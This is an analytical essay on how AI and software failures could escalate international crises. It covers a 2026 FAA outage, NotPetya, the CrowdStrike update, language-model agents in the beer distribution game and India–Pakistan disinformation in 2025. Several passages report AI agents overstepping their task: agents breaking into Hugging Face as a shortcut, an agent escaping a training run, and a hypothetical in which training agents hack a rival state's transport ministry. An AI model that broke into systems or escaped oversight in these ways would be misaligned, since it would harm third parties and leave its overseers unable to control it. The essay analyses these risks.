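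Governments can act much faster than investigators. In May 2019, during a weekend of fighting with Hamas, Israel said it had stopped a cyberattack. It then bombed the building in Gaza where it said the hackers worked. Israel was already at war with Hamas and confident about who was responsible. A government without that confidence would have more reason to wait, but it would face the same pressure to act.

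### A false alarm in November

American officials had to make this kind of judgement on Friday 13 November 2026. Communications failed at the regional centres that control high-altitude air traffic, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures from every airport in the country. *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026) reports that the failure alarmed the White House enough that it mobilised the Situation Room and national security staff.

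A reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether it could be a cyberattack or "some kind of an AI intrusion". Mullin replied that there was no sign of an attack but that he was ruling nothing out (Lynn, *Secretary Mullin Says “No Indication as of Yet” of a “Nefarious Attack”*). He said that because there are so many cyberattacks, "you make that assumption" when you investigate. The FAA lifted the order after about four hours and 20 minutes.

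Mullin later told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was behind this and other recent outages, though he was 98 percent certain they were not cyberattacks. Investigators linked the FAA's failure to the installation of new routers. A day after Mullin's remark, the agency switched off the new routers and went back to 25-year-old equipment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*).

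Officials behaved sensibly that day. They grounded the aircraft, a safe choice whatever the cause, and avoided naming a culprit. But if the routers had failed during a standoff with China, the same four hours would have been far more dangerous.

A government caught breaking into a rival's network can also falsely blame an AI company's test, and after the events of 2026 people will find that easier to believe.

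### An intrusion during a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. A company in A is training agents to forecast shipping delays, but some of the exercises can't be solved with the data provided. The agents infer that B's transport ministry has the missing data and break into its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* describes how Hugging Face became a victim in much the same way, because it looked like a shortcut to another goal.

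The ministry's network also schedules trains for B's army. When B's security staff see hundreds of intruders dividing up work and copying railway timetables, it looks to them like a military operation to delay B's troops. Acton described this danger for networks that serve more than one purpose.

B asks A for an explanation, and A's generals and spies truthfully deny any involvement. But a guilty government would deny it too, so the denial gives B no information. If B's leaders thought there was an 80 percent chance that A's government had ordered the break-in, they should still think so after the denial.

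The company's records would be better evidence. Suppose an innocent A has a 50 percent chance of finding and handing over convincing records within a day, and a guilty A has a 10 percent chance of forging equally convincing ones. If B receives such records, the chance that A is guilty falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 44 percent.

If none arrive, it rises to about 88 percent. Being innocent does not help A if the company hasn't noticed what its agents are doing, and OpenAI took nine days to notice.

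B now has two tempting options, and A could misread either. B could send its troops to the coast early, before anyone can stop the trains, and A would see a mobilisation. Or B could retaliate by disabling some of A's networks. A's leaders know they ordered no attack, so they would see B's retaliation as an unprovoked first attack. Although the intrusion was accidental, both governments would then be making deliberate decisions, each convinced that the other had started the conflict.

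Many things could stop this. B can disconnect the ministry's network, as Hugging Face shut its intruders out, and run the trains by telephone. B's investigators might notice that the intruders have damaged nothing and are also copying ferry timetables of no military use. A could search its own AI companies for the source, and if the two states had a channel for AI incidents like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September, A could use it to tell B what it found.

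B's leaders would also have decades of experience of tolerating espionage. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people, many of them with security clearances. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said half-admiringly that you had to salute the Chinese for what they did. The United States did not respond militarily. Lin-Greenberg's finding that leaders seldom stumble into war also suggests that B would show restraint. A single intrusion into a transport ministry would probably lead to a protest and password changes.

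That tolerance depends on a shared understanding of how spies behave. They work quietly, and a government that catches them can guess what they were told to find. Hundreds of agents that take whatever might help with a task are easy to notice, and their purpose is hard to guess. They might also move from the transport ministry into a military network that B's leaders would never accept as a target for spies.

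The company that owns the agents can do the most to shorten the crisis, because it can stop them and knows what task they had. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now intends to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. Two hours would be quick enough for A's government to give B a useful answer if the company told the government straight away.

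## NotPetya, 2017, and supply chains run by AI

OpenAI's agents did little damage to Hugging Face. NotPetya, a far simpler program with no AI in it, cost companies around the world billions of dollars in 2017. It was a weapon aimed at Ukraine, but it also stopped ports in other countries, interrupted vaccine production and disabled the records of two hospitals in Pennsylvania. Companies and armed forces now use AI to order supplies, plan repairs and choose routes. If many of them depend on the same few AI products, a fault in one product could spread in a similar way.

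### Through the tax software

About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses paid their taxes with M.E.Doc, a program from a local firm called Intellect Service. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), describes how the attackers reportedly got in by stealing an employee's password and exploiting a server that nobody had updated in four years. They then hid a back door in M.E.Doc's updates, which customers installed themselves.

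On 27 June 2017 the attackers used the back door to release NotPetya, which combined two existing tools. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years before hackers leaked it, let the program into Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. Mimikatz, written by a French programmer to demonstrate a weakness in Windows, then took passwords from the infected computer's memory. NotPetya could use those passwords to enter patched computers too, so a single unpatched machine could infect an otherwise patched network. NotPetya spread faster than anyone could respond, so it succeeded without being adaptive.

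A message on the screen demanded a ransom. Paying was pointless, because the attackers had built the program without a way to keep track of the codes that would unlock the files.

The Danish company Maersk, then the world's largest shipping line, had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odessa. Maersk ran 76 ports and about 800 ships, nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Its IT managers had warned about outdated software and too few barriers inside the network. Staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but it didn't count towards the managers' bonuses and never happened.

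NotPetya crippled Maersk's systems within minutes, but staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. Seventeen ports stopped. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, trucks queued outside, and refrigerated containers needed emergency power. Maersk could not take bookings until employees began accepting orders through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts and keeping records on paper.

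### A power cut in Ghana

Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers but no backup of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that mapped the network and controlled who could use which system. Each controller was supposed to restore itself from the others, but NotPetya wiped all the connected ones at once. The 150 copies gave hardly more protection than one because they were vulnerable to the same attack, which made this a common-cause failure.

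After calling hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact controller, in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected it from the network before the malware arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the machine's contents to Nigeria and handed them to a colleague, who flew them to Britain. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although full recovery took almost two months.

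Without that power cut the rebuilding would have taken longer, but nobody knows by how much. Steinberg and colleagues rely heavily on the journalist Andy Greenberg's account in WIRED, so the more colourful details are not independently confirmed.

### Who paid, and who was to blame

Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the costs reported by eight listed companies, which total about $1.8 billion and include $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at the delivery company FedEx. The Columbia study puts Merck's loss at $870 million. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems.

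The economists conservatively estimate that the companies' customers lost at least $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The peer-reviewed version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), reports the same fourfold increase.

But the study found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, or among the suppliers of the companies that NotPetya hit. The direct customers drew on savings and bank credit, kept investing and kept their staff. This is good evidence that one failure need not bring down a whole economy, though the attack came in ordinary economic conditions, when banks were willing to lend, whereas a war might bring several shocks at once.

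Estimates of NotPetya's total damage vary widely. Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House assessment of $10 billion. *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts the damage at over $1 billion worldwide and reports that NotPetya disabled 10 percent of Ukraine's computers and cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's estimate that 80 percent of the damage fell in Ukraine. ESET's figure can hardly be a share of financial losses, because 0.5 percent of Ukraine's GDP was about half a billion dollars, less than Merck alone lost.

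Financial losses also don't measure all of the harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley lost access to its surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week.

In February 2018, eight months after the attack, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand blamed Russia. Ukraine, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia did too, and Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland made statements of support, according to EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023). Russia's embassy in London replied that the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", TASS reported in *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but no court has tried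 them.

Sources disagree about whether Russia meant to hit foreign companies. Steinberg and colleagues think it did, to punish firms that did business in Ukraine. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes the main targets as Ukrainian and attributes the wider damage to the program's indiscriminate design. The British view seems more likely, since NotPetya also infected the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

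NotPetya did damage in Denmark and the United States, both NATO members, and the response was statements, sanctions and criminal charges. The two countries could wait eight months to respond because they were at peace with Russia. If NotPetya had shut down European ports while NATO was sending troops east, governments would probably have seen it as an attempt to block the reinforcements.

### The CrowdStrike update

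On 19 July 2024 a software update caused disruption on a similar scale without any attacker. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows. To keep up with new attack methods, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small, frequent updates that describe what to look for. At 04:09 UTC it released a faulty one. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but computers that had already received it were crashing.

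Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. They made up less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services.

The update required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the error because earlier tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. An automatic checker also passed the faulty update because it was built on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces of data. CrowdStrike then sent the update to everyone at once, without trying it on a small group first.

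Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage was an AI failure. CrowdStrike's Falcon software uses AI to detect attacks, but the company says the part that failed was separate from the AI.

By 29 July, about 99 percent of installations of the affected type were back online. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that, among the largest American companies excluding Microsoft, the six airlines had direct losses of about $860 million in total, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million. Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of outage, so it has an interest in the subject, but the contrast is believable because a factory can often make up a lost morning of production, while an airline that flies its passengers a day later has still delayed them.

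Companies can't solve the problem just by updating faster or slower. Those that had put off installing Microsoft's patch were more vulnerable to NotPetya, while those that quickly accepted updates from M.E.Doc or CrowdStrike installed NotPetya itself or a faulty file that crashed their machines. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1 percent of those 8.5 million machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. However, customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

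### Ten ports and one supplier

To see the effect of sharing a software supplier, suppose that each of ten ports has a 1 percent chance each year of a software failure that closes it. The ports could each have their own supplier, form two groups of five with one supplier per group, or all use the same supplier.

| Arrangement | Years with at least one closure | How often all ten close | Average closures per year |
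|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 9.6% | practically never | 0.1 |
| Two independent suppliers, five ports each | 2% | once in 10,000 years | 0.1 |
| One supplier for all ten | 1% | once in 100 years | 0.1 |

The average is the same in every row, so a company that looks only at averages will see no reason to avoid the shared supplier. It may even prefer that supplier, since bad years become rarer and there is only one system to maintain. But ships can go to the other nine ports if one closes, and have nowhere to go if all ten close at once. The losses of NotPetya's indirect victims likewise depended on whether they could buy elsewhere.

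A big supplier may also be safer than a small one. Intellect Service was a local firm with a badly neglected server, and a large cloud company would probably have maintained it better. If the shared supplier's annual risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, there would be a tenth as many closures on average, and all ten ports would close together only once in 1,000 years. Ten independent suppliers would still almost never fail together. The choice depends on how much worse it is to lose all ten ports at once than to lose them one at a time.

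The same reasoning applies to AI models and the cloud companies that run them. A hundred firms might buy ordering software from a dozen vendors without knowing that most of it relies on the same model. Two models from rival developers might run in the same data centres. In the two-supplier example, if one in ten of each supplier's failures came from a shared cloud provider, all ten ports would close about once in 900 years instead of once in 10,000.

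An armed force has the same problem when its staff work through one platform, such as GenAI.mil. The platform offers a choice of models, so staff can switch if one provider has an outage, but only if they know how and the platform itself is still working.

AI models can also fail less visibly than Falcon did when it crashed computers. If an update made a model slightly underestimate how much fuel a fleet needs, every customer would keep receiving forecasts that looked reliable.

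### How a small rise becomes a large one

Supply chains can also go wrong when every computer is working. In one common pattern, called the bullwhip effect, a small change in what customers buy causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

Suppose customers buy 100 crates of beer a week, and every business in the chain keeps half a week's supply in stock. One week customers buy 110. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold, plus 5 to raise its stock from 50 to 55. The wholesaler receives orders for 115, a rise of 15, and follows the same rule. The increase grows 1.5 times at each stage, so after four stages a 10 percent rise has become 51 percent (10 × 1.5⁴). For simplicity, this example ignores delivery delays.

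| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 115 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 123 | 108 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 134 | 100 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 151 | 83 |

In the second week customers are still buying 110, but the factory cuts production to 83 because the businesses have filled their shelves and no longer need the extra. Everyone in the chain has followed their own rule correctly. Delays make the swings worse, since a buyer whose goods are late may order them again.

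Business schools teach this with the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides every week how much to order. They pay for unsold stock and for late deliveries. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying. Players often forget about the beer they have ordered that hasn't arrived yet, so they order more and end up with far too much.

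### Language models play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, and cut costs by up to 80 percent. Even without special instructions or limits, Qwen's costs were 77 percent lower than the students', and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were 33 percent lower. The costs of an older model, GPT-4o mini, were roughly double the students'.

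The averages hide a lot of variation. The researchers ran each model 30 times in the same 25-week game.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in any run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |

A company that tried GPT-5 mini once and got a good result could have paid more than twice the average the next time. In the games Qwen played, customers bought the same amounts in every run, so all the variation came from the models. Their orders varied little between runs at the retailer but more at each stage up the chain, and the differences tended to grow from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip".

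The researchers tried asking the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and using the most common answer, but this didn't help. The model lacked a sound rule for ordering (it overreacted to late deliveries, for example), so asking again produced the same bad reasoning.

A spending limit worked better. When agents could not order more than their budget allowed, costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama, but by only 3 percent for Qwen, which had placed fewer panic orders to begin with. Further training on the game, with rewards based on the whole chain's costs, improved reliability most. All the models did better when they were given data on what customers were buying that week, but the more advanced ones did worse when five weeks of history and an analysis of it were added.

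*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about the bullwhip effect. Its agents, which used DeepSeek and GPT models, had information that demand varied randomly within a fixed range, so they had no good reason to overreact. The variance of their orders, a measure of how widely they swing, still rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain. Models with stronger reasoning had lower costs but amplified orders almost as much. A simple formula that adjusted stock to recent demand showed no clear amplification, which is a good reason to use a formula where one is adequate.

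However, those agents ordered more steadily than people. Without shared information, the average variance of their orders was between 29 and 58, against over 1,000 in both of the human studies that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison. The medians were much closer, because a few human teams with wildly varying orders dominated the human average.

When each agent could see the others' stocks and unfilled orders, the swings became smaller in every group of models. People benefit less consistently from shared information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which sharing stock information reduced the swings in human teams but did not eliminate them.

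So language models can probably manage a simple supply chain more cheaply than students, and with fewer disasters than the worst human teams, but the same set-up may still perform well in one run and badly in the next. Both experiments used one product and four businesses in a line. A real company has thousands of products and staff who may notice a strange order. Its suppliers can also phone to check an order, though automation tends to remove such calls.

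### Supplying an army

Armed forces have good reasons to want better supply software. For the 1991 Gulf War, the United States shipped about 40,000 containers to the region, and soldiers had to open more than half of them to find out what was inside. Programs such as the Air Force's PANDA, which predicts which parts will fail, can also keep aircraft flying when they would otherwise be grounded waiting for a spare.

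An enemy might do more harm by altering the data in such a program than by shutting it down. People notice a shutdown and can switch to the telephone, but if the program shows that a worn part is healthy, or that a nearly empty depot is full, they may not discover the error until they need the part or the supplies. An attacker could also inflate the orders of a few front-line units and let the headquarters above them amplify the error, as in the beer game.

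Small shortages can have large effects on equipment with many essential parts. Suppose an aircraft needs 20 kinds of part and each is available 99 percent of the time. The aircraft can then fly about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). If the availability of each part drops to 95 percent, the aircraft can fly only about 36 percent of the time. Ground crews take parts from aircraft that are out of action, so a real air force would lose fewer flights.

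Military supply also depends on civilian companies whose networks the armed forces do not control. An American subsidiary of Maersk carries cargo for the US military. In 2014 a Senate committee reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into contractors of the US Transportation Command 20 times in one year, and that the command knew of only two.

A supply shortage can push a country to escalate before it runs out. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese naval leaders expected their reserves to last about two years at most. Every month of negotiation would leave the fleet weaker, which became an argument for attacking that December. In the 1980s General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, warned that if the Soviet Union attacked, he would have to ask within days for permission to use nuclear weapons, because his forces would run out of ammunition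 and other supplies. He didn't want to use them early, but he would have had few other options.

Faulty supply software could create such a deadline by mistake. A commander who reads that his air-defence missiles will run out by Thursday may strike the enemy's launchers on Wednesday. If the forecast is wrong, he will have started or widened a war because of it. The shortage could also be real because an ordering program sent the missiles to the wrong port. The enemy would still see the same attack and would not know about the program's mistake.

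Usually, though, shortages slow wars down. General Patton's army ran out of fuel in France at the end of August 1944 and had to stop. A commander who is unsure he has enough supplies to attack may well decide to wait. The dangerous case requires leaders who expect their position to get worse, still have enough weapons for one large attack, and cannot quickly check whether the shortage is real. The beer-game experiments involved no enemy and no weapons, so they did not test how officers with an AI forecast would behave in that position.

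### What protection costs

The simplest protection is to keep more in stock. A port or an army with a month of supplies can survive a week of bad orders, and a commander with full depots is not forced to act before supplies run out. But stock ties up money, takes up space and goes out of date, and a large ammunition depot is a target.

A company also has too little reason to pay for this protection. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents a once-a-century loss of $300 million. It saves the company an average of $3 million a year, so the company will refuse to buy it. If the company's customers would lose four times as much as the company, as they did after NotPetya, the safeguard saves $15 million a year in total, which is more than it costs. These figures are illustrative apart from the fourfold ratio, but they show why governments may need to require or subsidise protection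 that no single company would buy.

Maersk lost only about 20 percent of its volume during the outage because employees handled the rest by hand. At TNT, the FedEx subsidiary, staff were still doing some jobs manually six weeks later. Both companies had people who understood the work. After ten years of AI agents placing the orders, a company might have too few such people left, and those who remained might never have done the work without a computer. Practising manual work for one week a year would take about 2 percent of working time, and managers under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

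Buying from several suppliers means paying for more licences, training and security checks. It also makes small failures more common and total failure rarer, as the table of ports shows. Using several suppliers protects against accidents better than against attacks, because an intruder needs only one weak supplier if the systems behind it are connected. NotPetya came in through a single computer in Odessa, and few barriers stopped it from spreading. Dividing the network would have contained much of the damage, but it would also have made it less convenient for offices to work together.

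A spending limit on AI agents is easy to set, but it needs an exception for emergencies. A sudden huge order in the beer game is nearly always panic, but in the first week of a war it may be what the troops need. Someone has to be able to raise the limit quickly and check the demand without relying on the agents' software.

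## False reports in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

In May 2025, false reports reached millions of people during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. Indian television falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked Pakistan's largest port, which was working normally. A video used an AI-generated voice to make a Pakistani general appear to admit the loss of two fighter jets.

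The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two sides attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery until they agreed to stop on 10 May.

Nobody has shown that a false report changed a military decision during the four-day conflict. But false reports could widen a war by deceiving a leader, making the public demand retaliation, leading people to disbelieve true warnings, or getting into the AI tools that analysts use to summarise public sources. There is some evidence for each danger, though much of it comes from other crises.

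### Old footage, video games and AI

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank. The most common trick on both sides was to reuse old pictures. Indian accounts presented the bombing of Gaza as strikes on Pakistani cities, and Pakistani accounts presented an oil tanker explosion in Dubai as a strike on Indian bases. Other accounts used clips from military video games.

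AI-made pictures and videos were less common, but one had the largest audience of any post in the table. The figures come from Khan and colleagues and from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Community Notes are short corrections that users of X write and rate.

| What the post claimed | What it really was | Views | Community Note |
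|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes wrecked Rawalpindi's stadium | AI image | 9.6 million | None |
| The Indian navy hit Karachi port | Plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistan's forces are ready to reply | Montage with a video game clip, from a Pakistani government account | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Karachi port is "in ashes" | Invention | 2 million | None |
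| A Pakistani general admits losing two jets | AI-altered video | 825,000 | None |

A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, so these numbers say little about how many people believed it.

Indian and Pakistani news outlets both spread false reports that did not depend on images. According to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026), a Washington Post investigation named Zee News, NDTV, Aaj Tak and Times Now among the channels that broadcast invented war news, such as the arrest of Pakistan's army chief and the surrender of its prime minister. The state-run Associated Press of Pakistan reported that Pakistani jets had destroyed an Indian S-400 air-defence system, and that India had fired ballistic missiles that landed on its own territory. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) calls both Pakistani stories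 entirely fictitious. EBU's *Operation Sindoor drives misinformation online* describes a video example, an old clip viewed 600,000 times that supposedly showed Pakistan's army blowing up an Indian brigade headquarters.

Some people spread false reports openly and on purpose. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account, told its more than 460,000 followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it."

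A later study of more platforms, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found the most harmful content on X and TikTok. The researchers could not see inside private WhatsApp groups, where some of the stories may have started, and did not try to measure the effect on public opinion.

### The attack on Karachi

The story of a naval attack began with implausible claims. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found a WhatsApp message claiming that the aircraft carrier INS Vikrant had reached Lahore, which is inland. At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X claimed that the whole port of Karachi was in ashes.

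At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi port. ISD thinks they relied on social media, but Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port* could not establish whether the channels took their pictures from social media or social media users took them from the channels. Aaj Tak played an air-raid siren during its report. A Zee News presenter said the navy had demolished the port, and viewers heard applause. India Today brought in a retired general to comment. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes a presenter who said it would be fun if the navy set fire to the port, and whose channel then showed what it said was footage from Karachi. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, also shared the story.

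At least one journalist, Sidhant Sibal, foreign affairs editor of the Indian channel WION, correctly posted on 8 May that there had been no naval action at Karachi. At 5.25 the next morning a Pakistani journalist posted a video of himself standing near the undamaged port.

Then the port's own X account announced that an Indian strike had caused heavy damage. Minutes later the port said that it was safe and that somebody had hacked the account. At 8.40 a.m., nearly ten hours after the first widely seen post, it said that everything was operating normally. Indian officials mentioned no naval attack in a briefing that day. ABP Ananda, which had shown the Philadelphia crash, left its online report up but replaced the picture without explaining why.

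The claim was plausible. An Indian vice admiral said on 11 May that warships were in position to strike targets including Karachi at a time of India's choosing. A foreign government watching Indian television on the night of the reports would have seen ten channels appear to confirm a major escalation.

### The general's confession

The other case is a deepfake, a recording or image that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. In this video, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to express regret over the loss of two JF-17 jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* traced the pictures to a press conference of 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. A detection program rated the sound 99 percent likely to be AI-generated but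 judged the pictures mostly real.

The video appeared on 8 May. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, and the Times of India, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported the confession as fact. All four later removed or rewrote their reports. The most popular copy on X had 825,000 views by 14 May.

On 8 May, an open-source intelligence account on X warned that the video appeared to have been altered, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. BOOM published a full debunking at 1.15 p.m. on 9 May, in Chatterjee (2025), *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*.

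Alt News noticed that the speaker's lips did not always match the words. But Nighat Dad, who runs Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told Australia's ABC in an article republished by RNZ (2025) that it was one of the most convincing deepfakes she had seen. She said only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu gave it away. Indian editors working in English or Bengali might easily have missed these errors.

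### Corrections against missiles

In the table, all times are Indian.

| | Started | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's opening strikes | 7 May, 1.05 a.m. | 1.30 a.m. | 25 minutes |
| Karachi story, until the port's full denial | 8 May, about 11 p.m. | 9 May, 8.40 a.m. | nearly 10 hours |
| Deepfake, until BOOM's report | 8 May | 9 May, 1.15 p.m. | over 13 hours |
| Call between the two armies, until the agreed halt | 10 May, 3.35 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 85 minutes |

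A full correction of either falsehood took far longer to appear than the armed forces would need to carry out a wave of strikes or agree to stop fighting. Sibal and the X account that doubted the video responded sooner, but neither could speak for the port or the general. The conflict lasted less than 100 hours, and the port took about a tenth of that time to deny the Karachi story.

The comparison overstates the danger, because both governments could check the reports without television. India's navy knew where its ships were, and Pakistani officials could telephone the port. Corrections matter more when a government cannot check a claim itself.

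One such claim appeared around midnight on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, when several prominent Indian accounts posted almost identical messages about a medical emergency caused by a radiation leak in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, and one shared a forged government letter. Some days later, the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. If the story had spread on 9 May, Indian leaders might have wondered whether their own missiles had hit a nuclear site, and how Pakistan would respond. A denial from Islamabad would not have settled the question, because a government might well hide such a leak.

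### When a leader believes a false report

The clearest example of a deceived leader predates modern AI. In December 2016 the website AWD News claimed that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Yaalon, had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Yaalon had left the job seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry publicly said the story was false, and the incident had no further consequences.

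Israel and Pakistan are far apart and were not in a crisis, so the mistake posed little danger. But Pakistan's defence minister had issued a nuclear warning without checking who his Israeli counterpart was, and it had not taken a deepfake to mislead him.

A hoax during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai in November 2008 went further. A man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, then reached Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. The caller had to impersonate Mukherjee without help, but today he could use software to copy a politician's voice from recorded speeches.

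In both cases the false message reached a senior person directly, without passing through staff who might have checked it. This is the main weakness AI could exploit, because a fake telephone call has to fool only one tired person for a few minutes, whereas any one of a million viewers might notice a fake shown to the public.

### An angry public

False reports could also put pressure on leaders by persuading the people they answer to. The Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022) cites the scholar Salma Shaheen's observation that crises between the two countries in the nuclear era have always begun with an act by a non-state actor. A false claim about who was behind such an attack, or how many people it killed, would therefore arrive just as leaders were deciding whether to respond.

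In May 2025, though, the television stories mostly told Indians that they were winning. Such stories also put pressure on a government to keep fighting, because viewers who think their forces have taken Islamabad will not see why it should stop. After Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri announced the ceasefire, he received so much online abuse that he locked his X account.

Khan and colleagues at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate write that online disinformation fed real escalation, but their evidence covers what people posted and broadcast, not how ministers reacted. The ceasefire is evidence against their claim, because both governments agreed to it less than two days after the wildest broadcasts, and India's leaders accepted the abuse that followed.

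### How persuasive AI is

Much of the worry about AI and public opinion rests on persuasion experiments. The largest comparison of AI with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

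Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved them by 5 points, professional fundraisers by 7, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4 points behind it.

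The AI beat the debaters mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate information.

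In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring for elections, but it matters much less in a four-day conflict, where a changed opinion can influence decisions before it fades.

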